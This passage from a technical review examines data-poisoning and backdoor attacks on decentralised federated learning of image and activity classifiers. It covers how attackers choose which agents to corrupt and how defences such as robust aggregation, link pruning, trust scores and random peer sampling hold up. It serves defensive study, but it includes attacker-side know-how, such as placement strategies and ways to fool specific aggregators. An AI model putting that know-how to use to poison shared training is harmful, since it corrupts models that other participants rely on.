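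Regular agents have no stamped images, so training on their own data does not reinforce the backdoor, and each agent along a path mixes in models without it. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that on a ring with one corrupted agent, the backdoor survived for only some hops from its source. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) trained 16 agents on CIFAR-10, with one attacker and different data at each agent. The backdoor's success rate ended above 80 per cent at the attacker's direct neighbours and above 60 per cent on average. *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also found that the backdoor signal weakens with distance, and that a backdoor split among several attackers succeeds far less often when the attackers are unevenly spread over the network.

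The attacker's neighbours are also best placed to notice it. In Biswas and colleagues' defence, each agent tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives. It rejects a suspicious model only if enough of the sender's other neighbours have reconstructed a similar trigger. This check works because a real backdoor produces similar patterns at different agents, while false alarms tend to produce unrelated ones. In their tests, the defence cut attack success rates from over 70 per cent to below 7 per cent. But it needs enough regular neighbours around every agent to confirm an alarm, so it too depends on where the corrupted agents are.

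### Six kinds of graph

There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five agents out of 50. Gabrielli and Tolomei search them in two stages. The first is a greedy search that adds one agent at a time, always the one that raises the score most, which takes 240 evaluations. The second tries swapping each chosen agent for each of the other 45, keeps the best swap, and repeats until no swap raises the score.

They tested the result on MNIST with 50 agents, five of them corrupted, over 30 rounds. All agents had the same mix of digits and used the weighted mean with Metropolis-Hastings weights. The six graphs had similar numbers of links, with an average of roughly four to five per agent:

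- The ring of cliques has ten complete groups of five, joined in a ring by single links.
- The dragonfly graph has ten such groups, each linked to four others.
- The scale-free graph grows as described earlier, with two links for each new agent.
- The community graph has five loosely connected groups of ten, with some agents better connected than others.
- The core-periphery graph has a dense core of ten agents and 40 sparsely linked ones around it.
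- The random geometric graph links agents that lie close together in a square.

The table compares five ways of choosing the corrupted agents. Eigenvector centrality rates an agent highly if its neighbours are also rated highly. The spread-out placement uses MaxSpAN-FL, which keeps corrupted agents apart. The method comes from *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025). In each cell, the first number is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when corrupted agents add a fixed disturbance, and the second is the backdoor's success rate in per cent.

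| Graph | Random | Highest degree | Eigenvector centrality | Spread out | Score, after exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 18.2 / 38.6 | 18.4 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 26.9 | 20.9 / 42.7 | 21.2 / 44.0 |
| Dragonfly | 19.8 / 41.4 | 19.9 / 39.1 | 18.5 / 32.6 | 20.7 / 46.0 | 20.8 / 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 / 19.7 | 19.6 / 49.6 | 18.4 / 39.2 | 17.1 / 34.3 | 20.5 / 59.5 |
| Communities | 16.1 / 27.2 | 20.6 / 56.0 | 19.7 / 47.1 | 16.5 / 29.7 | 21.3 / 64.7 |
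| Core-periphery | 13.1 / 17.0 | 19.3 / 50.4 | 18.8 / 46.6 | 17.1 / 31.9 | 20.8 / 60.6 |
| Random geometric | 15.2 / 32.3 | 15.3 / 29.3 | 9.1 / 14.7 | 18.4 / 35.6 | 20.6 / 48.9 |

Placing attackers by score was the best or nearly the best strategy in every case. Its advantage over random placement was largest where agents differed most in their connections. On the core-periphery graph, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 17 to 61 per cent, but on the dragonfly graph, where all agents have nearly the same number of links, the increase was only four percentage points.

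The advantage over simpler criteria is less certain. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, and the backdoor results vary widely. On the community graph, for example, the 95 per cent intervals are 56 to 73 per cent for the score and 43 to 69 per cent for the highest degree. The score's main strength is that it did well on all six graphs, while each simpler criterion did badly on at least one.

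The backdoor results also test the theory, because the score assumes a fixed disturbance and a backdoor is not one. The positions chosen using the score were still strong ones for an attacker.

### Why central agents can be a poor choice

On the random geometric graph, corrupting the five agents with the highest eigenvector centrality did less than half as much backdoor damage as corrupting five random agents. Agents whose neighbours have high eigenvector centrality tend to be close together, so choosing agents by this measure can put all five corrupted agents in one dense cluster.

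The score shows what they waste. With doubly stochastic weights, the disturbance that an agent sends out always adds up to one across the whole network, however it travels. Whatever fails to reach the regular agents must be at corrupted ones. With m corrupted agents, therefore,

R · score = m T − (total weight that flows among the corrupted agents, including back to themselves).

A good placement keeps that last term small. Suppose the attacker corrupts one entire group on the ring of cliques, and the group's two outside links belong to different agents. Each outside link has a weight of 1/6, so only 1/3 of a unit leaves the group in the first round. If the attacker instead corrupts one agent with an outside link in every second group, each of the five corrupted agents passes on 5/6 of a unit, for a total of 25/6, or 12.5 times as much.

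Gabrielli and Tolomei describe the score as capturing overlap between the areas that corrupted agents reach, but it does so only through this term. If two corrupted agents reach the same regular agent, the score adds their weights. A backdoor's success at one agent cannot exceed 100 per cent, so reaching that agent twice may help the attacker less than reaching two agents once. The score could therefore undervalue spreading out corrupted agents in backdoor attacks.

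Corrupted agents can also be too spread out. Consider two corrupted agents on the line of five after one round. The two ends are the farthest apart, but they score only 0.22 because they keep much of their weight. The centre and one of its neighbours are the most central pair, and they also score 0.22 because they send weight to each other. The second and fourth agents, which have two neighbours each and no link between them, score 0.44.

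### Spreading attackers apart

MaxSpAN-FL chooses which agents to corrupt without using a mixing matrix. To place m corrupted agents in a network of n, it assigns each agent a region of about n/m agents, built by moving outwards from that agent link by link. It picks the first corrupted agent at random, then repeatedly adds the agent whose region overlaps least with the regions of those already chosen.

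Piaseczny and colleagues also propose a hybrid that starts from the same positions and then moves each corrupted agent, with some probability, to its neighbour with the highest eigenvector centrality. It may repeat the move several times. The probability is lower in graphs where agents differ greatly in their number of links and where an agent's neighbours are often linked to one another.

They trained an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They usually used 25 agents, five of them corrupted, and drew 20 graphs of each type. Corrupted agents altered their own training images to raise the model's error and ignored all incoming models. Because these agents do not average, the earlier argument that doubly stochastic weights give every position equal influence in the long run does not apply to them.

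On geometric graphs with few links and identical data, regular agents ended with 19.9 per cent accuracy under the hybrid, 20.6 under MaxSpAN-FL, 21.4 under random placement and 34.3 under eigenvector centrality. Avoiding the central cluster mattered far more than the choice among the other three methods. On sparse scale-free graphs, however, eigenvector centrality led to lower accuracy (19.3 per cent) than the hybrid (20.4) or random placement (21.1).

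Final accuracy hides how fast an attack works, so Piaseczny and colleagues also add up the accuracy lost over all rounds after the attack begins. Their percentages compare these totals, but with different baselines:

| Setting, identical data | Better placement | Compared with | Difference in total accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 25 agents, fewest links | the two spreading methods | random | 17.2% |
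| Geometric, 25 agents, most links | the two spreading methods | random | 21.8% |
| Geometric, 50 agents, 5 corrupted | hybrid | random | about 45.3% |
| Geometric, 25 agents, 2 corrupted | hybrid | next best method | about 678.6% |
| Erdős-Rényi, fewest links | MaxSpAN-FL | next best method | about 9% |
| Scale-free, 25 agents, most links | hybrid | random | 16.7% |
| Scale-free, 25 agents, most links | MaxSpAN-FL | random | 14.5% |
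| Scale-free, 50 agents, 5 corrupted | hybrid | MaxSpAN-FL | 16.0% |
| Geometric, 10 agents, 1 corrupted | eigenvector centrality | hybrid | 13.1% |

The figure of 678.6 per cent means the hybrid did nearly eight times the damage of the next best method. The ratio is large probably because that method did very little damage with only two corrupted agents, so it is weak evidence of how well the hybrid would do elsewhere. Random placement came first in two settings with a medium number of links, one geometric and one scale-free, though by only 1.8 per cent in the geometric case.

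The last row of the table is consistent with the overlap explanation. A single corrupted agent has no others to overlap with, so it can simply take the most central position. Similarly, in scale-free graphs, eigenvector centrality beat the hybrid in networks of 10 and 25 agents but lost its lead as the number of corrupted agents grew. On Erdős-Rényi graphs, where agents have similar numbers of links and short paths to one another, placement made little difference.

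The gaps narrowed when agents held only a few classes each, and also when agents or links failed after the attacker had chosen its positions. On geometric graphs, accuracy under the hybrid was 21.9 per cent when 10 per cent of the agents and 2 per cent of the links failed, and rose to 27.6 per cent when 30 per cent of the agents and 20 per cent of the links failed. On scale-free graphs, random placement did the most lasting damage at all but the lowest failure rate.

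Piaseczny and colleagues support these results with a lemma intended to explain why eigenvector centrality is not the best criterion. The experiments are better evidence than the lemma, which assumes that all agents have the same number of links. In a connected graph of this kind, every agent has the same eigenvector centrality, so the criterion cannot distinguish between them.

### Degree, PageRank and a partial view of the network

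In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) compared placing attackers at random with choosing their positions by four measures. The first is an agent's number of links. The second, PageRank, scores an agent by the links it receives and the scores of the agents they come from. The third, effective network size, is an agent's number of neighbours minus the average number of links a neighbour has to the other neighbours, so it is high for agents that connect otherwise separate parts of the network. The fourth, the clustering coefficient, is the share of pairs of an agent's neighbours that are linked to each other.

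In a dense small-world graph of 60 agents, with 12 links per agent, three corrupted agents put triggers in half their training images and multiplied their updates by ten. When the regular agents had reached 90 to 93 per cent accuracy on clean digits, corrupted agents chosen by degree, PageRank or effective network size were generally about twice as successful as randomly chosen ones. By the time accuracy reached 97 per cent, the attack almost always succeeded wherever the corrupted agents were, so in this network their position affected only how soon the backdoor took hold.

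An attacker may not need to know the whole graph. Syros and colleagues also tested an attacker that could see only a fifth of the agents, all within three hops of a random starting point, and used PageRank to choose which of them to corrupt. With identical data, its success rate was lower during training but ended at 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for an attacker that saw the whole graph.

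They conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable because of their hubs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hubs, since the scale-free graph had 576 links, the small-world graph 360 and the Erdős-Rényi graph 166. A corrupted agent in the scale-free graph therefore had many more neighbours even if it wasn't a hub. Gabrielli and Tolomei's comparison is fairer because their graphs had similar numbers of links. Their scale-free graph was among the safest when attackers were placed at random and among the more vulnerable when they were placed by score.

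### Placement against robust aggregators

An attacker who chooses which agents to corrupt can raise the local contamination rate without corrupting more of them. *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel, 2024) showed this with 128 agents on MNIST. The agents used either the geometric median or Krum, which keeps only the received model closest to most of the others. Corrupted agents sent random numbers instead of models.

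With 30 per cent of agents corrupted at random, Krum reached 87 per cent accuracy on both small-world and scale-free graphs, compared with a baseline of 95 per cent without corruption. When Bhattacharya and colleagues instead corrupted the best-connected agents of the scale-free graph, Krum and the geometric median both still reached 89 per cent accuracy with 15 per cent of agents corrupted. With 25 per cent corrupted, accuracy fell to 5 per cent for Krum and 15 per cent for the geometric median.

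The local rate explains most of this. In large scale-free networks grown by preferential attachment, the best-connected quarter of the agents holds about half of all link ends. If these agents are corrupted, about half of a typical regular agent's neighbours are corrupted, which is the limit of what either rule is designed for. This problem does not appear in tests with a server or on a complete graph, because the local and global rates are the same there.

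Their small-world result is unclear. They corrupted the agent at one end of every rerouted link, since such links reach distant parts of the network. With 27 per cent of agents corrupted, the results give accuracies of 78 and 80 per cent, but the discussion gives a final accuracy above 90. Corrupting these agents did more damage than corrupting random ones only if the lower figures are right.

The trimmed mean failed in a similar way when Syros and colleagues corrupted six of their 60 agents, chosen by PageRank. Each agent trimmed one value from each end, and the backdoor still reached 100 per cent success. Trimming one value would have been too little even under random placement, because with 12 neighbours each, about 35 per cent of regular agents would have two or more corrupted neighbours. Syros and colleagues' own defence, which clips neighbours' updates ten times more tightly than an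 agent's own, reduced the backdoor's success to zero, with 96 per cent accuracy. Biswas and colleagues object that this defence depends heavily on well-chosen thresholds, and that Syros and colleagues give no method for setting them.

Gabrielli and Tolomei made the most direct comparison of attacker placements. They tested BALANCE, a robust aggregator from 2024, on the graphs from its original evaluation and changed only which four of the 20 agents were corrupted. Under BALANCE, an agent accepts a neighbour's model if it is close enough to the agent's own, and the allowed distance shrinks during training.

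| Graph | Backdoor success, original placement | Backdoor success, placement by score |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős-Rényi | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

The limit allows a neighbour's model to differ from the agent's own by 1.5 times the length of the agent's model at the start and by 0.9 times at the end, so a backdoored model that does well on clean images could easily pass. Under BALANCE, the backdoor sometimes even succeeded more often than under plain averaging, which Gabrielli and Tolomei attribute to the filter favouring malicious models that stay within the limit. An untargeted attack over 300 rounds also did progressively more damage from the new positions.

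In the ring, the exposure of regular agents depends heavily on where the corrupted agents are placed. Four corrupted agents side by side touch only two regular agents, and the farthest regular agent is eight hops away. If the four are spaced evenly, they touch eight regular agents, and every regular agent is within two hops of a corrupted one. Even spacing also cuts the regular subgraph into four separate lines, but the score measures only exposure. Against an aggregator that blocks false models, an attacker might do more harm by choosing agents whose removal disconnects the others.

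*Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* compares corrupting random agents with corrupting the best-connected ones, in networks of 100 or 150 agents with up to 30 per cent corrupted. Choosing the best-connected agents raised the backdoor's success by only one percentage point on average on small-world graphs, but by 48 points on graphs where a few agents have most of the links. The paper tests no robust aggregator, so it gives no evidence about defences.

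It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 38 points on those graphs, which would make the attack easy to notice. In a variant where each agent was online only a fifth of the time, 40 randomly placed corrupted agents did only about 5 per cent more harm than 20 well-connected ones.

### What random placement can test

Tests that place corrupted agents at random estimate the average damage over all positions. This is the right quantity when corruption is accidental, as with faulty sensors, or when an attacker has to take whichever devices it can break into. Failing such a test shows that a defence is inadequate, but passing may only mean that the test happened to draw favourable positions, even if it was repeated a few times. If one placement in a hundred is disastrous, five random draws have a 95 per cent chance of missing all of those placements. A test would need 299 draws to have a 95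 per cent chance of including at least one.

Computing the score takes much less computation than running 299 experiments, but passing a test with attackers at high-scoring positions does not prove safety either, because the score leaves out the data, the gradient steps and the defence. Piaseczny and colleagues also say it is unclear whether any of their own strategies comes close to the worst case.

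Random placement can also mislead a designer who is choosing between graphs. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's backdoor experiments, the core-periphery graph was the safest of the six under random placement and the dragonfly graph the most vulnerable. When the attacker used the score to choose positions, the backdoor succeeded 61 per cent of the time on the core-periphery graph and 45 per cent on the dragonfly graph. Five agents drawn at random include only one from the core on average, while an attacker who knows the graph can choose all five from the core.

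## Changing the graph during training

On a fixed graph, an attacker who secures good positions keeps them throughout training. If the links change, those positions may lose their value. Agents can cut links to neighbours they suspect, use outside information to decide whom to trust, or draw new neighbours every round.

A changing graph doesn't have to be connected in every round. Suppose agents 1 and 2 average their values in one round while agents 3 and 4 do the same, and in the next round agents 2 and 3 average their values while agents 1 and 4 do the same. Neither round's graph is connected, yet after both rounds all four agents hold the exact average of their starting values.

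### Cutting suspected links

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides training into three phases. The agents first use an existing robust aggregator until the regular agents' models nearly agree. Each agent then tests its neighbours once and ignores those that fail from then on. For the rest of training, it averages the remaining models with no defence.

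The test checks whether a neighbour's data come from the same distribution as the regular agents' data. Each agent splits a reserved sample into two halves, computes a gradient on each, and sends both gradients, g and g', to its neighbours. Agent i makes a robust estimate m_i of the typical gradient and gives neighbour j the score

S_ij = (g_j − m_i) · (g'_j − m_i),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For a regular neighbour, the two differences are independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. False data push both gradients in the same direction, which gives a large positive score.

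The agent then uses the negative scores to estimate how many regular neighbours it would cut by mistake. Because regular scores are symmetric around zero, the number of scores below −r is a good estimate of how many regular neighbours score above r. The agent chooses the lowest threshold r at which this estimate is at most a fraction α of the number of neighbours it would cut. With α = 0.2, it can cut ten neighbours only if at most two scores are below −r.

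Zhang and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee, both with high probability:

- An agent cuts all its corrupted neighbours, provided that their gradients differ enough from regular ones and the reserved samples are large enough.
- If an agent has many corrupted neighbours, the share of its cuts that are wrong is at most slightly above α. If it has few, it makes at most 2(ln m)³ wrong cuts, where m is the number of agents.

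The second guarantee matters for connectivity. The pruning theorem applies the connectivity threshold for Erdős-Rényi graphs to the graph that remains after wrong cuts. If each regular agent loses at most a share β of its regular links, the regular subgraph almost certainly stays strongly connected, provided that m·p·(1 − β) is well above ln m, where p is the original link probability. This means that information can travel from every regular agent to every other. The theorem needs strong connectivity because cuts work in one direction, so agent i may ignore j while j still listens to i.

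The theorem requires β to be at least 4(ln m)³/((m − 1)p) and below 1. The experiments use m = 150 and p = 0.5, which makes the minimum 6.8, so the theorem does not cover them. The limit on wrong cuts is 252 per agent, more than the 149 neighbours an agent can have. With p = 0.5, the theorem applies only from about 4,900 agents.

Cutting links was unlikely to split the network in these experiments. With 30 corrupted agents among the 150, a regular agent has about 60 regular neighbours and 15 corrupted ones. If it cuts its links to all 15 and a fifth of its cuts are wrong, it loses about four regular neighbours.

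### How wrong cuts split a sparse graph

Wrong cuts are much more dangerous when agents have few neighbours. An example is a network of six regular agents and no corrupted ones, arranged in two triangles joined by one link, where every agent has the same kind of data. The agent at each end of the link scores its three neighbours. In effect, it ranks them by the absolute size of their scores and cuts from the top until it reaches a negative score. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, it cuts 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 of a neighbour on average, so it cuts any particular neighbour with probability 7/24, or 29 per cent.

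The link between the triangles survives in both directions with probability (17/24)², or about 0.50. Both ends cut it about 8 per cent of the time, and each triangle then trains alone. This does limited harm because the two triangles have similar data.

The remaining 41 per cent of cases, in which only one end cuts the link, can be worse. The triangle that made the cut trains alone, while the other is still influenced by it but cannot influence it in return. One-sided cuts generally make influence unequal, and the method corrects for this by dividing each agent's gradient by an estimate of that agent's influence. In the triangle that has lost its influence, this estimate approaches zero. Under Metropolis-Hastings weights it shrinks tenfold about every 33 rounds, so the gradient steps grow at the same rate and training there eventually becomes unstable. The convergence theorem excludes this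 case by assuming that the regular agents remain strongly connected.

### What the test can and cannot detect

Zhang and colleagues trained small image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with five random seeds per setting. On MNIST, when 20 per cent of agents were corrupted and used inner product manipulation, IOS alone reached 10.9 per cent accuracy. Using IOS for only the first 30 rounds and then cutting links raised accuracy to 97.4 per cent. The gain over BALANCE was negligible, from 97.2 to 97.3 per cent.

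Missing even one corrupted neighbour can ruin a training run, because the last phase has no defence. With 10 per cent corrupted agents, IOS and the same attack, 99.9 per cent of regular agents caught all their corrupted neighbours, but average accuracy was only 78.8 per cent. Each of the five runs had 135 regular agents, so a single failure among all 675 would give the 99.9 per cent figure. Four successful runs and one collapsed run would also give roughly the average accuracy reported.

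The guarantees assume that a corrupted agent computes both gradients from the same false distribution, which is a narrower kind of attack than "Byzantine" in the paper's title suggests. A true Byzantine agent could shift the two gradients it sends in opposite directions. Its score would then be strongly negative, and the rule never cuts a neighbour with a negative score. It could also behave correctly during the test and attack afterwards. Zhang and colleagues leave behaviour that changes over time as an open question.

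They also assume that all regular agents draw their data from one distribution. If the two triangles held different digits, the neighbour across the link would fail the test for the same reason that earlier outlier rules discarded such neighbours. The assumption explains how the method can converge to the exact solution, even though Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that a well-disguised adversary makes this impossible. Under this assumption, an adversary cannot pass as a regular agent with unusual data, because no regular agent has such data. But a shared distribution also removes most of the error that the method is meant to eliminate, since the error left by ClippedGossip, for example, is proportional to heterogeneity.

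### Trust signals from outside the training

Messages alone are not always enough to identify corrupted agents. In the three-group network of Gaucher and colleagues, the groups are interchangeable, so analysing the models cannot identify the corrupted group, but information from another source can.

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, consider agents such as robots that communicate by radio. The strength and direction of a radio signal show roughly where the sender is, and a mismatch with its reported position is a reason for suspicion. In each round, agent i receives a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how trustworthy neighbour j is. Any single number may be misleading, but the method makes two assumptions about them:

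- The average is above 0.5 for regular neighbours and below 0.5 for corrupted ones.
- The numbers are statistically independent of one another.

An agent adds up how far its numbers for a neighbour lie above or below 0.5, and trusts the neighbour if the total is positive. Suppose the numbers average 0.6 for regular neighbours and 0.4 for corrupted ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, the chance of misjudging a neighbour after t rounds is at most e^(−0.02t), which is 14 per cent after 100 rounds and 0.005 per cent after 500. Summing this bound over all rounds shows that the agent misjudges the neighbour in at most 50 rounds on average. With probability one, the mistakes therefore eventually stop, and from then on every regular agent averages only with regular neighbours.

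Once the corrupted agents are excluded, further training can undo the damage they did. Their values have to lie in a known bounded region, which limits how far they can push the other agents before then. The step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the gradients can still move the models any distance. Shrinking steps would let a stubborn agent take control of the network if nobody excluded it, but after the exclusion they bring the regular agents to the exact minimum of their joint objective.

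The only condition on the graph is that the subgraph of regular agents is connected. A line or a dumbbell is enough, although trimming fails on both. A star with a corrupted centre does not meet the condition. The number of corrupted neighbours does not matter, and the theorem allows them to send different values to different neighbours. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a survey of such methods, notes that convergence is possible even when more than half of the network's connectivity consists of malicious links. Topology still affects the speed of convergence.

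This result depends mostly on the signals. A radio measurement can expose a device that lies about its position, but a phone that reports its true position and trains on flipped labels would look regular. Its average signal would be above 0.5, so other agents would trust it no matter how many observations they collected. The proof also requires strongly convex loss functions, which excludes neural networks. Agents can reduce early errors by collecting signals for some time before they trust anyone, but this delays the start.

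### Trust in reports about the network

Mobile devices such as phones and watches often meet new neighbours, and may rely on others' reports of who is connected to whom. In *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026) treat false reports as a sign of corruption. In their protocol, DMTT, each agent sends a signed list of its neighbours along with its model. If agent j has just delivered a message to agent i, j's list should include i. Agent i keeps a running count of confirmations and contradictions, gives evidence less weight as it ages, and converts the count into a trust score between 0 and 1.

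A neighbour's model has to pass three checks before it gets any weight:

1. The neighbour's trust score is at least 0.25.
2. The model does well enough on the agent's own data, with a compatibility score at least 0.6 times that of the agent's own model.
3. The model's length is at most five times that of the agent's own.

The agent then averages with at most five of the neighbours that pass. If a neighbour starts with one unit of evidence on each side, two contradictions in a row lower its score to 0.23, which is enough to exclude it.

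The protocol also differs from most methods in this field because it aims to give each agent a model that suits its own data, so it may separate agents whose data are very different. The convergence theorem measures progress towards the joint solution of one compatible group, not of all regular agents.

If the checks exclude every corrupted agent, Vaishnav and colleagues obtain the usual kind of bound for decentralised SGD, with a topology term proportional to (τ² + σ²)/p², where τ² measures heterogeneity within the group, σ² is sampling noise and p is the rate at which averaging reduces disagreement. Dropping incompatible neighbours lowers τ² but may also lower p, so it helps only if the reduction in τ² outweighs any reduction in p.

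If the checks are imperfect, the bound on the squared gradient gains a term of about 8ρ²/η², where η is the step size. The drift ρ includes the total weight of the surviving corrupted models multiplied by their greatest length. With the experiments' step size of 0.01, a total corrupted weight of 0.001 and models of length 10 add 8 to the bound. Halving the step size would raise this to 32. Smaller steps leave the regular agents less able to resist, as with the stubborn agent earlier.

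The theorem doesn't quite match the tested protocol. It assumes that weights are doubly stochastic and that disagreement falls in every round, but DMTT's weights are generally asymmetric. Vaishnav and colleagues list asymmetric weights as future work.

They simulated 100 moving agents that learned to recognise physical activities from sensor data, with 10 to 80 per cent of the agents corrupted. The corrupted agents sent very noisy models and listed only one another as neighbours. On UCI HAR, a smartphone dataset with six activities, the regular agents' accuracy was as follows:

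| Corrupted agents | DMTT | Training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 0.936 to 0.960 at the two ends | 0.920–0.923 |
| 40–60% | 0.880–0.907 | 0.919–0.922 |
| 80% | 0.908 | 0.927 |

Plain averaging never exceeded 0.22. The paper claims that DMTT matches or beats training alone at every level of corruption, but its figures conflict with this from 40 per cent corruption upwards. On PAMAP2, a harder dataset with 12 activities, the paper reports an advantage for DMTT at every level.

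DMTT gave corrupted models zero weight in all runs, but this attack was easy to detect. The corrupted agents' neighbour lists always omitted the recipient, which is what the trust score checks. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 on each of about 177,000 parameters, which gives the parameter vector a length of roughly 4,200. A new network of this size usually has a length of around ten, so the third check would probably have been enough on its own. An attacker that lists its neighbours truthfully and alters its model only slightly would be a more informative test.

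### Drawing new neighbours every round

Agents can replace their neighbours instead of judging them. In *Epidemic Learning* (2023), each agent sends its model to a few randomly chosen others in every round. This works well without attackers, but a corrupted agent could ignore the limit and send its model to everyone. If ten of 100 agents were corrupted and each regular agent sent its model to 15 others, a regular agent would receive about 13.5 regular models per round and all ten corrupted ones.

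*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* has agents request models instead of sending them. Each agent asks s randomly chosen peers for their models and merges these with its own using a robust aggregator. A corrupted agent can no longer send its model to agents that did not request it. It also gains nothing from its position in the network, because every agent is equally likely to draw it. The remaining risk is that some draws contain many more corrupted agents than average.

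Suppose an agent draws 15 of its 99 peers, of which 10 are corrupted. The chance of drawing exactly k corrupted ones is

C(10, k) · C(89, 15 − k) / C(99, 15),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The average is 1.5, and the chance of five or more is 0.66 per cent, or about one draw in 151. But 90 regular agents draw in every round, so in 45 per cent of rounds at least one of them meets five or more. The table extends this to a training run of 200 rounds, with 18,000 draws in total.

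| Corrupted peers in a draw | Chance per draw | Expected number of such draws in the run | Chance of at least one in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.66% | 119 | nearly 100% |
| 6 or more | 0.066% | 12 | nearly 100% |
| 7 or more | 0.0041% | 0.73 | 52% |
| 8 or more | 0.00015% | 0.026 | 2.6% |

An aggregator that tolerates four corrupted models would therefore receive more than four about 119 times. To be 97 per cent sure that no agent ever receives more than it can tolerate, the agents have to allow for seven corrupted models among the 16 they merge, or 44 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the network is corrupted. A few agents on a fixed graph may have too many corrupted neighbours permanently, whereas with random draws every agent has too many occasionally and can usually recover in the next round. However, the guarantee requires that no agent ever exceeds the limit.

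The main result of *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* is that the number of draws needs to grow only logarithmically with the network's size, but the constants are large. For the example above and a 95 per cent guarantee, the general formula requires 428 peers, but only 99 are available. For 100,000 agents with the same share corrupted, it requires 635, which is about 50 per cent more for a network a thousand times larger.

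The convergence proof has an even stricter requirement, that the aggregator's squared error be less than a sixth of the variance among the regular models it receives. No aggregator can achieve this if four of 16 models may be corrupted. Suppose 12 models hold 0 and four hold 1. The aggregator has to return 0, because the four may be corrupted, and the regular models would then have no variance. But if the corrupted models are among the zeros, the regular ones have a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9, so the squared error is 1/9, half the variance.

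By the same argument, the proof can only cover draws in which fewer than an eighth of the models are corrupted. In the network of 100, an agent would have to draw more than 80 of its peers to guarantee this. The method seems to tolerate more corruption in practice. Reported results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are good with up to 20 per cent of agents corrupted, and accuracy is comparable to that of methods in which every agent contacts every other.

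### Biased draws and chosen neighbours

These probabilities assume that every agent can draw uniformly from the whole network. In an open network, a corrupted participant may register several identities or recommend other corrupted agents to anyone seeking new peers. If each of the ten corrupted agents registers one extra identity, the list grows to 109 names, 20 of them corrupted. The chance of drawing five or more corrupted names then rises from 0.66 per cent to 10.8 per cent, and the expected number of draws per run with eight or more rises from 0.026 to about 17.

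Agents may also have good reasons not to draw uniformly. When their data differ, a model unlike an agent's own probably contains more that is new to it. Cox, Ioannou and Decouchant (2026), in *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning*, build their method, Morph, on this idea. Agents compare models by cosine similarity, which measures whether two models point in the same direction, and choose neighbour j with a probability proportional to

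e^(−β · similarity to j).

The experiments use β = 500, so a difference of 0.01 in similarity makes one neighbour about 150 times as likely to be chosen as another. Agents estimate their similarity to peers they have not met from figures that their neighbours pass on.

If agents choose only the peers whose models differ most from their own, the network can fragment. Suppose there are four groups of agents, and the models in A and B differ most from each other, as do those in C and D. Agents in A then choose only agents in B, and vice versa. The same happens with C and D, so no information passes between the two pairs of groups. Cox and colleagues prevent this by adding some neighbours at random. In their simulations with up to 2,000 agents, two random links per agent were enough to keep the graph connected.

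Morph performed almost as well as the complete graph in training without corrupted agents. With 100 agents, three links each and very different data, it reached 68.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.3 on the complete graph, 61.5 on a fixed random graph and 60.8 with epidemic learning. The epidemic learning result may understate how well random draws can perform, because Cox and colleagues report that an average of 14 agents received no model, while uniform, independent draws would leave out only about five.

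Morph favours dissimilar models, while most robust aggregators favour similar ones, and an attacker could exploit this. If a corrupted agent sent its target's model back with the sign reversed, the similarity would be −1, the lowest possible, and the target would rank that agent first. The agent could also pass on false similarity figures to promote other corrupted agents. Morph then averages all received models equally, so nothing limits the effect of the corrupted ones.

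The random links would offer some protection. Cox and colleagues base them on Brahms, a 2008 method for drawing nearly uniform samples even when Byzantine participants try to bias them. But if corrupted agents had captured all of an agent's other links, the random ones would be its only possible contact with regular agents. With two such links and 10 corrupted agents among 99 peers, the chance that both lead to corrupted agents is 0.9 per cent. Each time the links change, roughly one of the 90 regular agents would hear only from corrupted agents.
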